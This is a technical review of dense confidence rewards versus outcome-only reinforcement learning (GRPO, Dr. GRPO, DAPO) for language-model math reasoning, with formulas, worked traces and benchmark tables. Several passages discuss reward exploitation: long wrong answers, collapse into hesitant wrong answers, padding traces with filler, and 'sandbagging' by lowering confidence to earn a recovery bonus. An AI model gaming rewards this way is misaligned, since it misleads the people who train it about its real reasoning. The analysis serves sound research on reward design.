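# Dense confidence rewards compared with outcome-only reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks

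## Outcome-only training and what the comparisons measure

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This is now a standard way to improve the mathematical reasoning of language models. The model writes out its working, called the trace, and then states a final answer. Mathematics suits the method because a program can compare that answer with a known solution without anyone reading the trace. Training is outcome-only when this comparison supplies the only reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the plainest version, in which a response earns 1 if it contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

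The outcome-only rule is easy to compute and hard to game, but it gives a single number for a trace that may run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Since 2025 several research groups have added a dense confidence reward, which depends on how likely the model is to give the correct answer at various points in the trace. It is called "dense" because it arrives many times per trace. The groups report higher accuracy, faster learning and shorter reasoning than with outcome-only training. The strength of this evidence depends on which version of outcome-only training they compare against and what their scores measure.

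### How outcome-only training assigns credit

Most of the studies build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network, a critic, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO drops the critic and compares several answers to the same question with one another. In its first form a learned reward model scored the answers; later work put the automatic check in its place. If R_i is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

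A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The advantage is a signed weight. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that trace more likely after the update, and a negative one makes them less likely. A clipping rule limits how far a token's probability can move in one update and still improve the objective.

Take a question for which the model samples eight answers, two of them correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation arrives at +1.62 and −0.54. Nothing below turns on this.)

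Every token in a trace receives the same advantage. If one of the six wrong traces sets up the problem correctly for 900 tokens and then makes a sign error in the last 100, all 1,000 tokens get −0.58. Similarly, a dead end in one of the two correct traces gets +1.73, even if it runs for a page before the trace recovers. Over many questions, good steps appear more often in correct traces than in wrong ones, so training works, but it needs many samples to distinguish the useful steps from the rest.

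When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CONFCLIP* that the same happens when all eight are right. All-wrong groups are common on hard questions. A model that solves a question 5% of the time will get all eight answers wrong about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

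### The outcome-only baselines

Researchers have patched GRPO several times, and the comparisons in the literature use different patches as their baseline.

Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, removes two divisions from GRPO. The first is the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example above become +0.75 and −0.25. That division gives every mixed group the same overall weight, so a question with one correct answer in eight counts as much as a question with four in eight. Without it, the typical size of the advantage is 0.33 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so questions with mostly right or mostly wrong answers count for less. The second is the division by response length. Under GRPO, the penalty per token for a wrong trace of 4,000 tokens is a quarter of that for a wrong trace of 1,000 tokens, which favours long wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments,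 responses kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses much shorter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the fix when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

DAPO makes four changes:

- It raises the upper limit of the clipping rule, which gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely.
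- It keeps sampling until the batch contains only questions with both right and wrong answers.
- It averages the loss over all tokens, where GRPO averages within each response first.
- It handles overlong responses separately, with a penalty that grows as a response nears the length limit.

*DAPO* (2025) reports the cumulative effect on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, for a model with 32 billion parameters. Plain GRPO reached 30%. The successive additions brought it to 36, 38, 41, 42 and finally 50%, with the last and largest step coming from the removal of all-right and all-wrong groups. That is twenty points from repairs to outcome-only training alone. A study that compares its new reward with plain GRPO has therefore set itself a much easier task than one that starts from DAPO. (DAPO scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0. Because GRPO's formula subtracts the mean and divides by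 the spread, this leaves the advantages as they were.)

REINFORCE++ has two variants, and the relevant one here is "with baseline". In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) subtract the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but then divide by the standard deviation over the whole training batch. They worry that dividing by the group's own standard deviation would make the advantage very large when a small group has nearly equal rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, the effect is limited because the advantage cannot exceed √7 ≈ 2.65. The problem is more serious for large groups or graded rewards.

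The dense methods often build on one of these repairs. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) builds on Dr. GRPO and also uses it as the baseline, which makes the comparison clean. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the standard deviation out of its formula but reports its headline gains over plain GRPO. It also reports a comparison with Dr. GRPO, which is the closer control. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines DAPO's sampling with REINFORCE++'s normalization and compares the result with both methods.

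### What a dense confidence reward adds

Dense confidence rewards require a measurement inside the trace. The trainer cuts the trace at some point, appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and has the model answer immediately, which is called a forced answer. Yoon and colleagues measure the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, while *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) samples several forced answers and calculates the share that are correct. Either number is an intermediate confidence, and the text between two measurements is a segment. Most of the methods reward a segment for raising the intermediate confidence, but their formulas differ.

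In one trace that Yoon and colleagues examined, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas (which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients) raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 4.83, making that answer about 125 times as likely. The routine algebra around it changed the log-probability far less. Outcome-only training would have given all those steps the same advantage. A dense reward can also score the 900 good tokens differently from the 100 bad ones in the wrong trace above, and it can rank segments within a group where all eight answers are wrong. It needs no new labels, because the final check already uses the correct answer.

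Like a dense confidence reward, a process reward model scores individual steps, but it is a separate model that must be trained, usually on step-by-step labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes these labels as "expensive and scarce". *DeepSeekMath* tried GRPO with a process reward model and found it better than outcome supervision. *VeriGate* (2026) uses one only when every sampled answer is wrong.

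The other related approach rewards confidence in the whole answer. ConfClip, the method of Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the outcome reward by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. *ConSteer-RL* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar term, computed over the full response, its last tokens or the boxed answer alone. Both methods produce one number per response, so all the tokens in a trace still share one advantage. That number reflects the model's confidence in what it wrote, right or wrong, whereas intermediate confidence tracks the correct answer.

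The difference affects training. When every answer in a group is wrong, ConfClip penalizes the least confident answer least, so subtracting the group mean gives that answer a positive advantage. Zhang and colleagues saw training collapse into hesitant wrong answers until they limited the range of the reward. Miao and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding all-wrong groups, as DAPO does. Gains from whole-answer methods are therefore weak evidence about dense rewards, even though both are described in terms of "confidence".

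### The quantities compared

Final accuracy usually means pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Studies estimate it differently. Yoon and colleagues generate one answer per problem by always choosing the most probable next token, then average over three training runs. Wang and colleagues sample answers randomly and average four evaluation runs, while Wu and colleagues average sixteen. More evaluation runs give a steadier estimate for one trained model but don't measure how much the result would change if the model were trained again.

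Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and it can be far higher than pass@1. A problem that a model solves 5% of the time contributes 5% to pass@1 and about 81% to pass@32. Zhang and colleagues report that, after GRPO training, a small model solved 13.3% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 runs, but its average success rate was 1.8%. A method may improve one measure without changing the other. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many samples but did not raise pass@k, and suggests that training made the model more likely to produce correct answers it could already find.

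Accuracy per training step is the usual measure of learning speed, where a step is one round of sampling, scoring and updating. Yoon and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of steps. However, a step with a dense reward takes more compute because of the forced answers. Accuracy per unit of compute corrects for this, and Wu and colleagues approximate it by plotting accuracy against hours of training. A comparison is compute-matched when both methods receive the same total computation, including the computation used to measure confidence.

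Trace length is the average number of tokens a model generates per problem, and shorter traces take less compute to generate. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model gave responses 25.1% shorter and scored 6.7 points higher in accuracy than the same model before any reinforcement learning. Compared with DAPO, an outcome-only method trained on the same data, responses were 11.9% shorter and accuracy was 3.1 points higher. Only the comparison with DAPO is evidence of what the dense reward contributed. The choice of baseline also affects the length comparison, because GRPO's length division encourages long wrong answers, while DAPO directly penalizes overlong ones.

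### The benchmarks

The same handful of tests recurs in nearly every study.

| Benchmark | Content | Problems | Value of one problem, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 | US invitational competition, whole-number answers | 30 each | 3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | US competition, easier than AIME | 40 or 83 | 2.5 or 1.2 |
| MATH500 | sample from MATH, a large set of school competition problems | 500 | 0.2 |
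| Minerva Math | university-level science and mathematics | 272 | 0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad-level mathematics | about 675 | 0.15 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, multiple choice | 448 | 0.2 |

Papers use two versions of the AMC set under nearly the same name, so their AMC results are not always from the same test. Liu and colleagues' scores of 43.4% and 45.8% fit 36 and 38 correct answers out of 83, while Wu and colleagues' scores fit a set of 40 problems.

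Studies often summarize results with a plain average over benchmarks, which gives the 30 problems of AIME as much weight as the 500 of MATH500. In an average over five benchmarks, one extra AIME problem solved adds 0.67 points, while one extra MATH500 problem adds 0.04. Many of the reported average gains are between one and four points, so a few AIME problems can account for much of a gain, even apart from sampling error.

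Yoon and colleagues and Wang and colleagues train on problems from MATH, whose training set has 7,500 problems. Wu and colleagues use about 17,000 problems with whole-number answers from the DAPO project. Gai and colleagues add Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. For example, it can reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 with (467 + 524) − 55. A program can generate as many Countdown puzzles as an experiment needs and set their difficulty by changing how many numbers they use and how large those numbers are.

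## How intermediate confidence is turned into a reward

A dense confidence reward depends on how the trainer measures confidence within the trace and how it converts those measurements into advantages. Methods with nearly identical descriptions can differ in both, and so reward different parts of the same trace.

### Measuring confidence

Some methods score the known answer after each cut, and others sample forced answers and count the correct ones. Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward (PACR), the method of Yoon and colleagues, scores the answer token by token and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. If c_k is the confidence after step k, then

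ln c_k = Σ_l ln p(answer token l | question, steps 1 to k, earlier answer tokens).

This makes c_k the probability of the whole answer. A step ends at a line break or a full stop, and a fragment of fewer than five tokens joins the previous step. GRPO-VPS, the method of Wang and colleagues, also scores the correct answer, but it divides the trace into segments that each contain about the same number of tokens where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain.

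*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MRT, a method that samples forced answers. MRT divides the trace into "episodes", which end where the model breaks off its line of thought with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". At the end of an episode, it inserts a message that time is up, closes the thinking section and lets the model answer. SHAPE, from Ai and colleagues, samples eight forced answers of at most 16 tokens each at each cut in the trace. Progressive confidence shaping, from Gai and colleagues, samples ten at each of six evenly spaced points.

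Estimating confidence from the share of sampled answers that are correct is noisy. If the true success rate is 50%, a share based on ten answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 22 points. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 would be too small to detect. Sampled shares are also impractical for rewards that use logarithms, because a share can be zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Scoring the probability the model gives to the reference answer avoids sampling noise, but it tests only one way of writing that answer. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the model is about to write 0.5, the score may be low, whereas a good automatic check of sampled answers would accept both forms.

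Wu and colleagues do both in Step Potential Advantage Estimation (SPAE). They sample short forced answers to find out how certain the model is, whether or not it is right. The measure is the entropy H of its next-token distribution, which is low when the model strongly prefers one token:

certainty = average over the samples of exp(−mean H per token).

They score the correct answer separately, as the average probability of its tokens. This average can be far from PACR's probability for the whole answer. Suppose the correct answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 1, because the first token determines the other two. The whole answer has probability 0.1, but the average is 0.7.

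### Six formulas applied to one trace

The table shows what each formula gives for each segment of a correct five-segment trace, before any scaling within the group or batch. Confidence is 0.05 before any reasoning, then 0.10, 0.60, 0.55, 0.95 and 1.00 after successive segments. For SHAPE, the table assumes segments long enough to receive the largest discount. SPAE also uses certainties, which the table assumes are 0.40, 0.40, 0.70, 0.65, 0.95 and 1.00 at the same points.

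| Segment | Confidence | PACR: log gain | GRPO-VPS and MRT: difference | SHAPE: discounted difference | SPAE: change in potential | Progressive shaping: share of bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.10 → 0.60 | 1.79 | 0.50 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.60 → 0.55 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.105 | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| 4 | 0.55 → 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.305 | 0.718 | 0.320 |
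| 5 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.050 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.630 | 1.345 | 0.725 |

PACR starts from the log gain, C_k = ln c_k − ln c_{k−1}. Segment 1 doubles the confidence and gains 0.69, while segment 4 multiplies it by only 1.73 and gains 0.55. GRPO-VPS ranks these segments in the opposite order because their differences in confidence are 0.05 and 0.40. The logarithm favours early progress on hard questions, but it also magnifies changes that hardly affect the outcome. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 gains 2.30, slightly more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

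PACR has two versions. Sparse-PACR takes the proportion of steps with a positive gain, here four out of five, and adds it to the outcome reward with a weight. The size of the gains doesn't matter. Dense-PACR gives each step a return that includes later gains, discounted by a factor γ:

G_k = C_k + γC_{k+1} + γ²C_{k+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, for example, the five returns are 2.67, 2.19, 0.45, 0.59 and 0.05. Segment 3 lowered confidence, but its return is positive because confidence rose in later segments. Min-max scaling is then applied at each step k across the traces in the group, so the lowest return at that step becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The scaled return is multiplied by a weight and added to that step's outcome advantage.

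**GRPO-VPS** uses the plain difference and ignores later gains. The advantage of segment k is

A + 1.2 × (c_k − c_{k−1}),

where A is the trace's reward minus the group mean. If two of eight answers are correct, a correct trace has A = 0.75, and the five segments of the example get 0.81, 1.35, 0.69, 1.23 and 0.81. A wrong trace in the same group has A = −0.25, so a segment in it gets a positive advantage if it raises confidence by more than 0.21.

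**MRT** defines the progress of an episode as the same kind of difference, with the success rate of forced answers as the confidence. If μ is the model's way of answering when cut off, and J(μ | prefix) is its success rate after a given prefix, then

progress of episode j = J(μ | prefix including episode j) − J(μ | prefix before episode j).

The training objective is the expected outcome reward plus α times the expected sum of these terms. Qu and colleagues implement it in two ways. In one, they sample complete traces, keep the correct ones with the most accumulated progress, and train the model to imitate them. The differences add up to the total rise in the success rate of forced answers since the start, so this procedure cuts each trace where that rate is highest.

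The reinforcement-learning version stops a trace after a random number of episodes and samples several completions from there. Half continue the reasoning and half answer at once. GRPO compares them all in one group, so the method never computes the differences explicitly. If 90% of the continued completions and 60% of the immediate answers are correct, the group mean is 0.75. The continued completions average 0.15 above the mean, and the immediate answers 0.15 below. If the immediate answers are correct more often, the signs reverse.

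**SHAPE** discounts the potential at the end of each segment. A potential is a number that expresses how promising an unfinished trace is, and SHAPE uses the confidence c_k. The advantage of a segment is

R + α × (γ_k × c_k − c_{k−1}), with α = 0.3,

where R is the outcome reward. The factor γ_k falls steadily from 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 for a segment of a chosen reference length, and stays at 0.9 beyond that. Rearranged, the term in brackets is the plain difference minus (1 − γ_k) × c_k, a charge that grows with both the segment's length and the confidence reached. A long segment that re-checks a settled answer starts and ends at 1.00, and its term is −0.10.

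The length penalty can outweigh a real gain in confidence. Segment 5 in the table raises confidence but scores −0.05, and it would score zero at half the reference length. Ai and colleagues noticed this risk and derived a lower limit of 0.875 for the discount. They treat a step from 7/8 to 1 as the worst case, which assumes eight forced answers per cut. With twenty, a step from 0.95 to 1.00 would be possible and the limit would be 0.95. Finally, SHAPE gives more of each segment's advantage to the tokens where the model was unsure.

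**SPAE** combines correctness and certainty into one potential:

Φ = 1.5 × correctness × certainty + 0.5 × correctness − certainty.

The potential is +1 when the model is certain and right, −1 when it is certain and wrong, and 0 when it has neither certainty nor correctness. At a correctness of 0.05, the potential is −0.16 if certainty is 0.2 and −0.81 if certainty is 0.9. Confidence in the correct answer alone could not distinguish these two cases. Wu and colleagues rescale the changes in potential across the whole batch to between 0 and 1, take exponentials and subtract the batch average. A step that raises the potential less than is typical for the batch can therefore receive a negative reward.

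SPAE also multiplies the outcome advantage by a factor that shrinks with each step at which the potential exceeds 0.9. After n such steps the factor is 1 − α(1 − e^(−n)), where α is SPAE's own parameter, so nearly two thirds of the possible reduction comes after the first step. This gives less credit for checking an answer the model has already found. The factor also applies to negative advantages, so if a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, the later steps receive a smaller outcome penalty, and the reward for changes in potential has to supply the correction.

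**Progressive confidence shaping** measures confidence at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the trace and computes

penalty = η × (0.5c₀ + 0.3c₁ + 0.1c₂ − 0.1c₃ − 0.3c₄ − 0.5c₅).

The method subtracts the penalty from the advantage of every token in the trace, so a negative penalty is a bonus. In the example, the bonus is 0.725η. The measurements are dense, but unlike PACR's dense version, GRPO-VPS and SHAPE, the method doesn't distinguish good segments from bad ones within a trace.

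### Rewarding any rise or discouraging early certainty

The six weights in progressive shaping sum to zero. A trace whose confidence is 0.9 at every checkpoint therefore has a penalty of zero, and so does one that stays at 0.05. A trace that rises earns a bonus. Regrouping the terms shows how much each rise is worth:

bonus = η × (0.5Δ₁ + 0.8Δ₂ + 0.9Δ₃ + 0.8Δ₄ + 0.5Δ₅),

where Δ_k is the change in confidence over the k-th fifth of the trace. A jump from 0.05 to 1.00 earns 0.475η in the first fifth and 0.855η in the middle one. With plain differences, as in GRPO-VPS, the same jump is worth 0.95 wherever it occurs.

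Gai and colleagues discourage early certainty because they see it as a sign that the model has settled on an answer and is using the remaining text to justify it. They had a second language model look for logical flaws in reasoning traces. On a commonsense test, traces with early certainty contained 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 in traces where certainty built gradually. The gap was much smaller on two of the three other tests (2.78 compared with 2.50 on graduate-level science, and 1.14 compared with 1.05 on multi-step puzzles).

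That analysis measured how often forced answers agreed with the model's own final answer. The training reward instead measures agreement with the correct answer, so its penalty for early certainty applies to traces that find the correct answer early. A model that commits immediately to a wrong answer has low confidence in the correct one throughout, so it receives only the usual penalty for being wrong.

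Gai and colleagues also want wrong traces to earn partial credit when forced answers along the way are correct. But with these weights, only those at 60% of the trace or later earn credit, and earlier correct answers count against the trace. A wrong trace whose forced answer is correct at the 20% mark but wrong from 40% onward scores lower than one whose forced answers are never correct.

Since the checkpoints are fractions of the trace, the measured timing of a rise in confidence depends on the trace's length as well as its reasoning. Filler at the beginning would move a rise from the first fifth towards the middle and increase the bonus. The formula rewards this in the same way as slower, more careful work, so evidence that progressive shaping improves reasoning has to come from the traces and the accuracy.

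### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for progress can backfire in reinforcement learning. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on an earlier paper of the same name, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the learner for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

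The earlier paper gives a remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a potential Φ(s) to every state s and pay the learner for changes in it. A move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount that the learner applies to future rewards. Riding away from the goal now costs as much as riding towards it earned, so circles bring no profit. In a reasoning task the state is the question plus the trace so far, and a move is the next segment.

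The proof rests on a telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for a task that ends after N moves. If U is the original total reward, the total with shaping is

U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the starting potential Φ(s₀) and the final potential Φ(s_N). The starting potential is the same whatever the learner does, so only the final potential can favour one course of action over another. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 100 and the other with none. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000 respectively, the learner prefers the state with no reward for most values of γ. He concludes that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends.

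In the worked trace, with γ = 1, the five differences sum to 0.95. Exact shaping would add a sixth term of −1.00 at the end, for a total of −0.05. Every other trace for the same question would also total −0.05, whether right or wrong, so shaping would change how credit is spread along complete traces but not how they rank. If a trainer summed the terms and gave every token the total, GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group mean.

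The guarantee holds for any potential, even an inaccurate one. Grześ notes that, under mild conditions, it also holds when the potential changes during training, as a model's confidence does. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any reward not of this form may change which behaviour is best, unless it only rescales the original reward. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is.

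Exact shaping should therefore change how fast a model learns but not the best behaviour it can achieve. How much it helps depends on the potential. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the true value of each state, meaning the reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from there. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, so a method that only speeds up learning can still finish a study with higher accuracy. A gain that persisted after both methods had stopped improving would be harder to explain by faster learning alone.

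### Where the methods depart from exact shaping

None of the six methods satisfies all the conditions, but some departures matter more than others.

All of these methods measure confidence at or near the end of the trace and leave it in the sum. This does little harm with plain differences, because the confidence by then is close to the chance that the final answer is correct, so the remaining term acts like a second outcome reward. It matters more with logarithms. For example, in PACR without min-max scaling and with γ = 1, the return of step k is ln c_end − ln c_{k−1}, where c_end is the confidence at the end of the trace. The second term is fixed before the step begins, so the step can affect only ln c_end.

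Averaging the logarithm of confidence penalises low values heavily. Suppose one way of reasoning always ends with a confidence of 0.5, while a second ends at 0.98 in 60% of cases and at 0.02 in the other 40%. The second is correct about 60% of the time, against 50% for the first, but its average log confidence is lower, at −1.58 against −0.69. The log reward is therefore higher for the less accurate method, and the outcome reward has to outweigh this difference.

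Min-max scaling takes PACR further from exact shaping. Consider two correct traces that both start at a confidence of 0.05. Trace A reaches 1.00 in the first of five steps, and trace B stays at 0.05 until the last. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 3.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 for A and 1.97, 2.18, 2.43, 2.70, 3.00 for B. In a group of only these two traces, scaling would turn the returns into 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Trace B would get the full bonus for steps 2 to 4, which left its confidence unchanged, because its gain was still to come and A's had already occurred.

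Min-max scaling also stretches small differences, so returns between 0.00 and 0.02 spread over the range from 0 to 1 just as returns between 0 and 5 do. Yoon and colleagues compared it with a more conventional method, which subtracts the average return of the other traces and can therefore penalize a step. The conventional method learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy, which they attribute to premature convergence.

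Sparse-PACR has a milder form of the bicycle problem, because it counts rises in confidence and ignores the size of falls. A trace with confidences of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.02 rises in three of its four steps and earns 0.75, although it ends below where it began. The worked trace, which ends at 1.00, earns 0.80. However, the bonus can't exceed 1, no matter how many rises a trace contains.

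GRPO-VPS departs from exact shaping in a less obvious way. Exact shaping adds the difference in confidence to a reward, and the learner then sums rewards over the rest of the trace. Wang and colleagues add the difference directly to the advantage of one segment, so the terms do not cancel. If the measured confidence equalled the model's true chance of finishing correctly, the difference would equal the advantage a perfect critic assigns to the segment. On average, it would then push the model in the same direction as the outcome reward, with less noise. If the confidence is inaccurate, the method favours segments that improve an immediate answer, even where a different segment would have led to a better final one.

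SHAPE deliberately departs from exact shaping. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a discount based on segment length "theoretically alters the original policy", and they want this change because the original reward gives no credit for brevity. They prove the weaker property that, if α is below 0.5, every correct trace has a higher total reward than every incorrect one, so a short wrong answer cannot outscore a long correct one. The discount can still change which correct trace scores best.

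SPAE also breaks the telescoping sum through its exponentials, batch scaling and reduced outcome credit, again partly to shorten responses. Progressive shaping breaks it with unequal weights, so a rise in confidence in the middle of a trace and an equal fall at the end no longer cancel.

Ai and colleagues raise a related objection to MRT. In their version of its formula, the advantage of a segment is R + α(R − c), where c is the confidence at the start of the segment. They argue that this encourages "sandbagging", in which the model lowers its own confidence to earn a larger bonus for recovering. In their experiments, drops in confidence became more frequent at times late in MRT training but declined steadily under SHAPE. The formula only partly supports the objection. The starting confidence is fixed before the model writes a segment, so if the bonus applies to that segment alone, it doesn't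 reward the earlier text that lowered the confidence. The incentive appears if the trainer adds several such bonuses into one reward for the whole trace. MRT's own definition, based on the change in confidence over each episode, doesn't create the incentive even then, because a drop and the later recovery cancel.

### What PACR's proposition proves

Yoon and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for rewarding rises in confidence. In Proposition 1, they state that the expected log gain of a step is never negative if the step is drawn from the model's distribution given the correct answer. They call this distribution an oracle policy, and assume that a capable model that knows the answer will write sound reasoning towards it.

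The proof uses Bayes' rule. Let Y be the correct answer, H the trace so far and h the next step. Then

C = ln p(Y | H, h) − ln p(Y | H) = ln p(h | H, Y) − ln p(h | H).

Averaged over steps drawn from p(h | H, Y), this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of h, which measures how far apart they are. This divergence is never negative, which proves the proposition.

During training, however, the model draws its steps from p(h | H), without access to the answer. If confidence equals the model's true chance of ending at the correct answer, the chance before a step is the average of the chances after it, so the expected change in confidence is zero. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the expected gain in log confidence is zero or negative.

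For example, let the current chance be 0.5, with two equally likely next steps that lead to chances of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Steps drawn | Chance of the good step | Average confidence afterwards | Average log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the answer, as in training | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.51 |
| With the answer known | 0.9 | 0.82 | +0.37 |

Conditioning on the correct answer makes a step more likely if that step more often leads to the answer. This proposition is true, but it holds equally for a model that reasons badly. A step that states a lucky guess also raises the probability of the correct answer, so the oracle distribution favours it too. The link to sound reasoning depends on an assumption about what a model writes when it is given the answer, which the proof doesn't test.

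The evidence for a link between rising confidence and good reasoning has to come from experiments. Yoon and colleagues found that confidence rose in a larger share of steps in correct traces than in incorrect ones. This is weak support, because selecting traces that ended well also selects those in which confidence rose. Their comparison among correct traces is more informative. Traces that GPT-5 judged coherent had a larger share of rising steps than those it judged to have reached the answer by flawed logic. When comparing two steps, GPT-5 also tended to pick the one with the larger confidence gain as more important. These results suggest that rises in confidence carry some information about the quality of reasoning, as judged by another model.

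### Why forced answers behave differently

The zero-change result applies to the model's true chance of finishing correctly, whereas a forced answer measures its chance of being correct if it stops now. Qu and colleagues treat answering at once and continuing to reason as two policies, though the same network does both. They leave open which way of answering gives the best reward.

Long multiplication illustrates the gap. A model that would get the answer right 95% of the time with written working may have almost no chance if it must answer immediately. During a routine calculation, its chance of eventually getting the answer right hardly changes, while its forced-answer confidence climbs from near zero to near one as it writes down partial results. Wang and colleagues found that average confidence in the correct answer did increase as reasoning progressed, and more so in traces that ended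 correctly.

Confidence can also stop rising. Qu and colleagues cut off the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model after different numbers of episodes and made it answer. In solutions with six to ten episodes, the answers became more accurate with each episode. In solutions with 41 to 45, extra episodes didn't help and sometimes made the answers worse.

The proof of Proposition 1 requires the same consistency. Bayes' rule relates the confidence before a step to the average confidence after it, but the trainer measures the two by prompting the model separately for an immediate answer, and nothing in the network forces them to satisfy this relation. The proposition is therefore an approximation for the confidence that PACR measures.

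The upward drift makes the reward denser, but it can also put credit in the wrong place. Suppose one segment chooses the right substitution for an integral and the next three carry out the algebra. The choice may decide whether the model eventually succeeds, yet barely raise the probability of a correct immediate answer. The last lines of algebra then receive most of the reward. With exact shaping, this would only slow learning, because a poor potential doesn't change which behaviour is best. That guarantee doesn't hold for methods that add the gain directly to a segment's advantage, as GRPO-VPS does.

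## Comparisons on models trained to write short solutions

Yoon and colleagues tested PACR, and Wang and colleagues tested GRPO-VPS, mainly on models that solve a problem in a page or two. Both groups used Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of open models trained for mathematics. They trained on problems from MATH, sampling eight answers per question and cutting responses off at about 3,000 tokens. Such a run fits on one machine with eight graphics processors, so both groups could compare several models and test their methods with parts removed. Their average gains over outcome-only training range from 0.6 to 3.0 points.

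### PACR and the weight of AIME

Yoon and colleagues tested PACR on Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Qwen3-4B, a general model, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. They trained the smallest model on all of MATH and the other two only on its three hardest levels. They reran the baseline, Dr. GRPO, instead of copying published scores. PACR gives the outcome advantage a weight of 0.9 and the dense advantage a weight of 0.1, the best pair in a small search.

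The table compares Dr. GRPO (first number) with Dense-PACR, the version that scores individual steps. The scores come from greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), and Yoon and colleagues describe them as averages over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 → 23.3 | 30.0 → 43.3 | 40.0 → 46.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.0 → 49.4 | 56.6 → 56.1 | 63.8 → 63.4 |
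| MATH500 | 76.8 → 77.4 | 81.8 → 81.9 | 88.4 → 86.8 |
| Minerva Math | 32.3 → 31.7 | 34.6 → 35.6 | 33.8 → 36.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.0 → 39.0 | 45.2 → 46.1 | 46.8 → 55.0 |
| Average of the five | 41.7 → 44.2 | 49.6 → 52.6 | 54.6 → 57.6 |
| Mean gain without AIME | +0.6 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Gain if every problem counts equally | +0.4 | +0.8 | +3.5 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the outcome reward. Those models averaged 24.2, 26.5 and 26.9%. Dr. GRPO added 17 to 28 points, and Dense-PACR added another 2.5 to 3.0.

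On the two Qwen2.5-Math models, most of Dense-PACR's gain over the baseline comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Dense-PACR solved three more of them than the baseline at 1.5 billion parameters and four more at 7 billion. In a plain average over five benchmarks, these extra problems account for 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained by the smaller model and 2.7 of the 3.0 gained by the larger one. On Qwen3-4B, two extra problems account for 1.3 of the 3.0 points gained.

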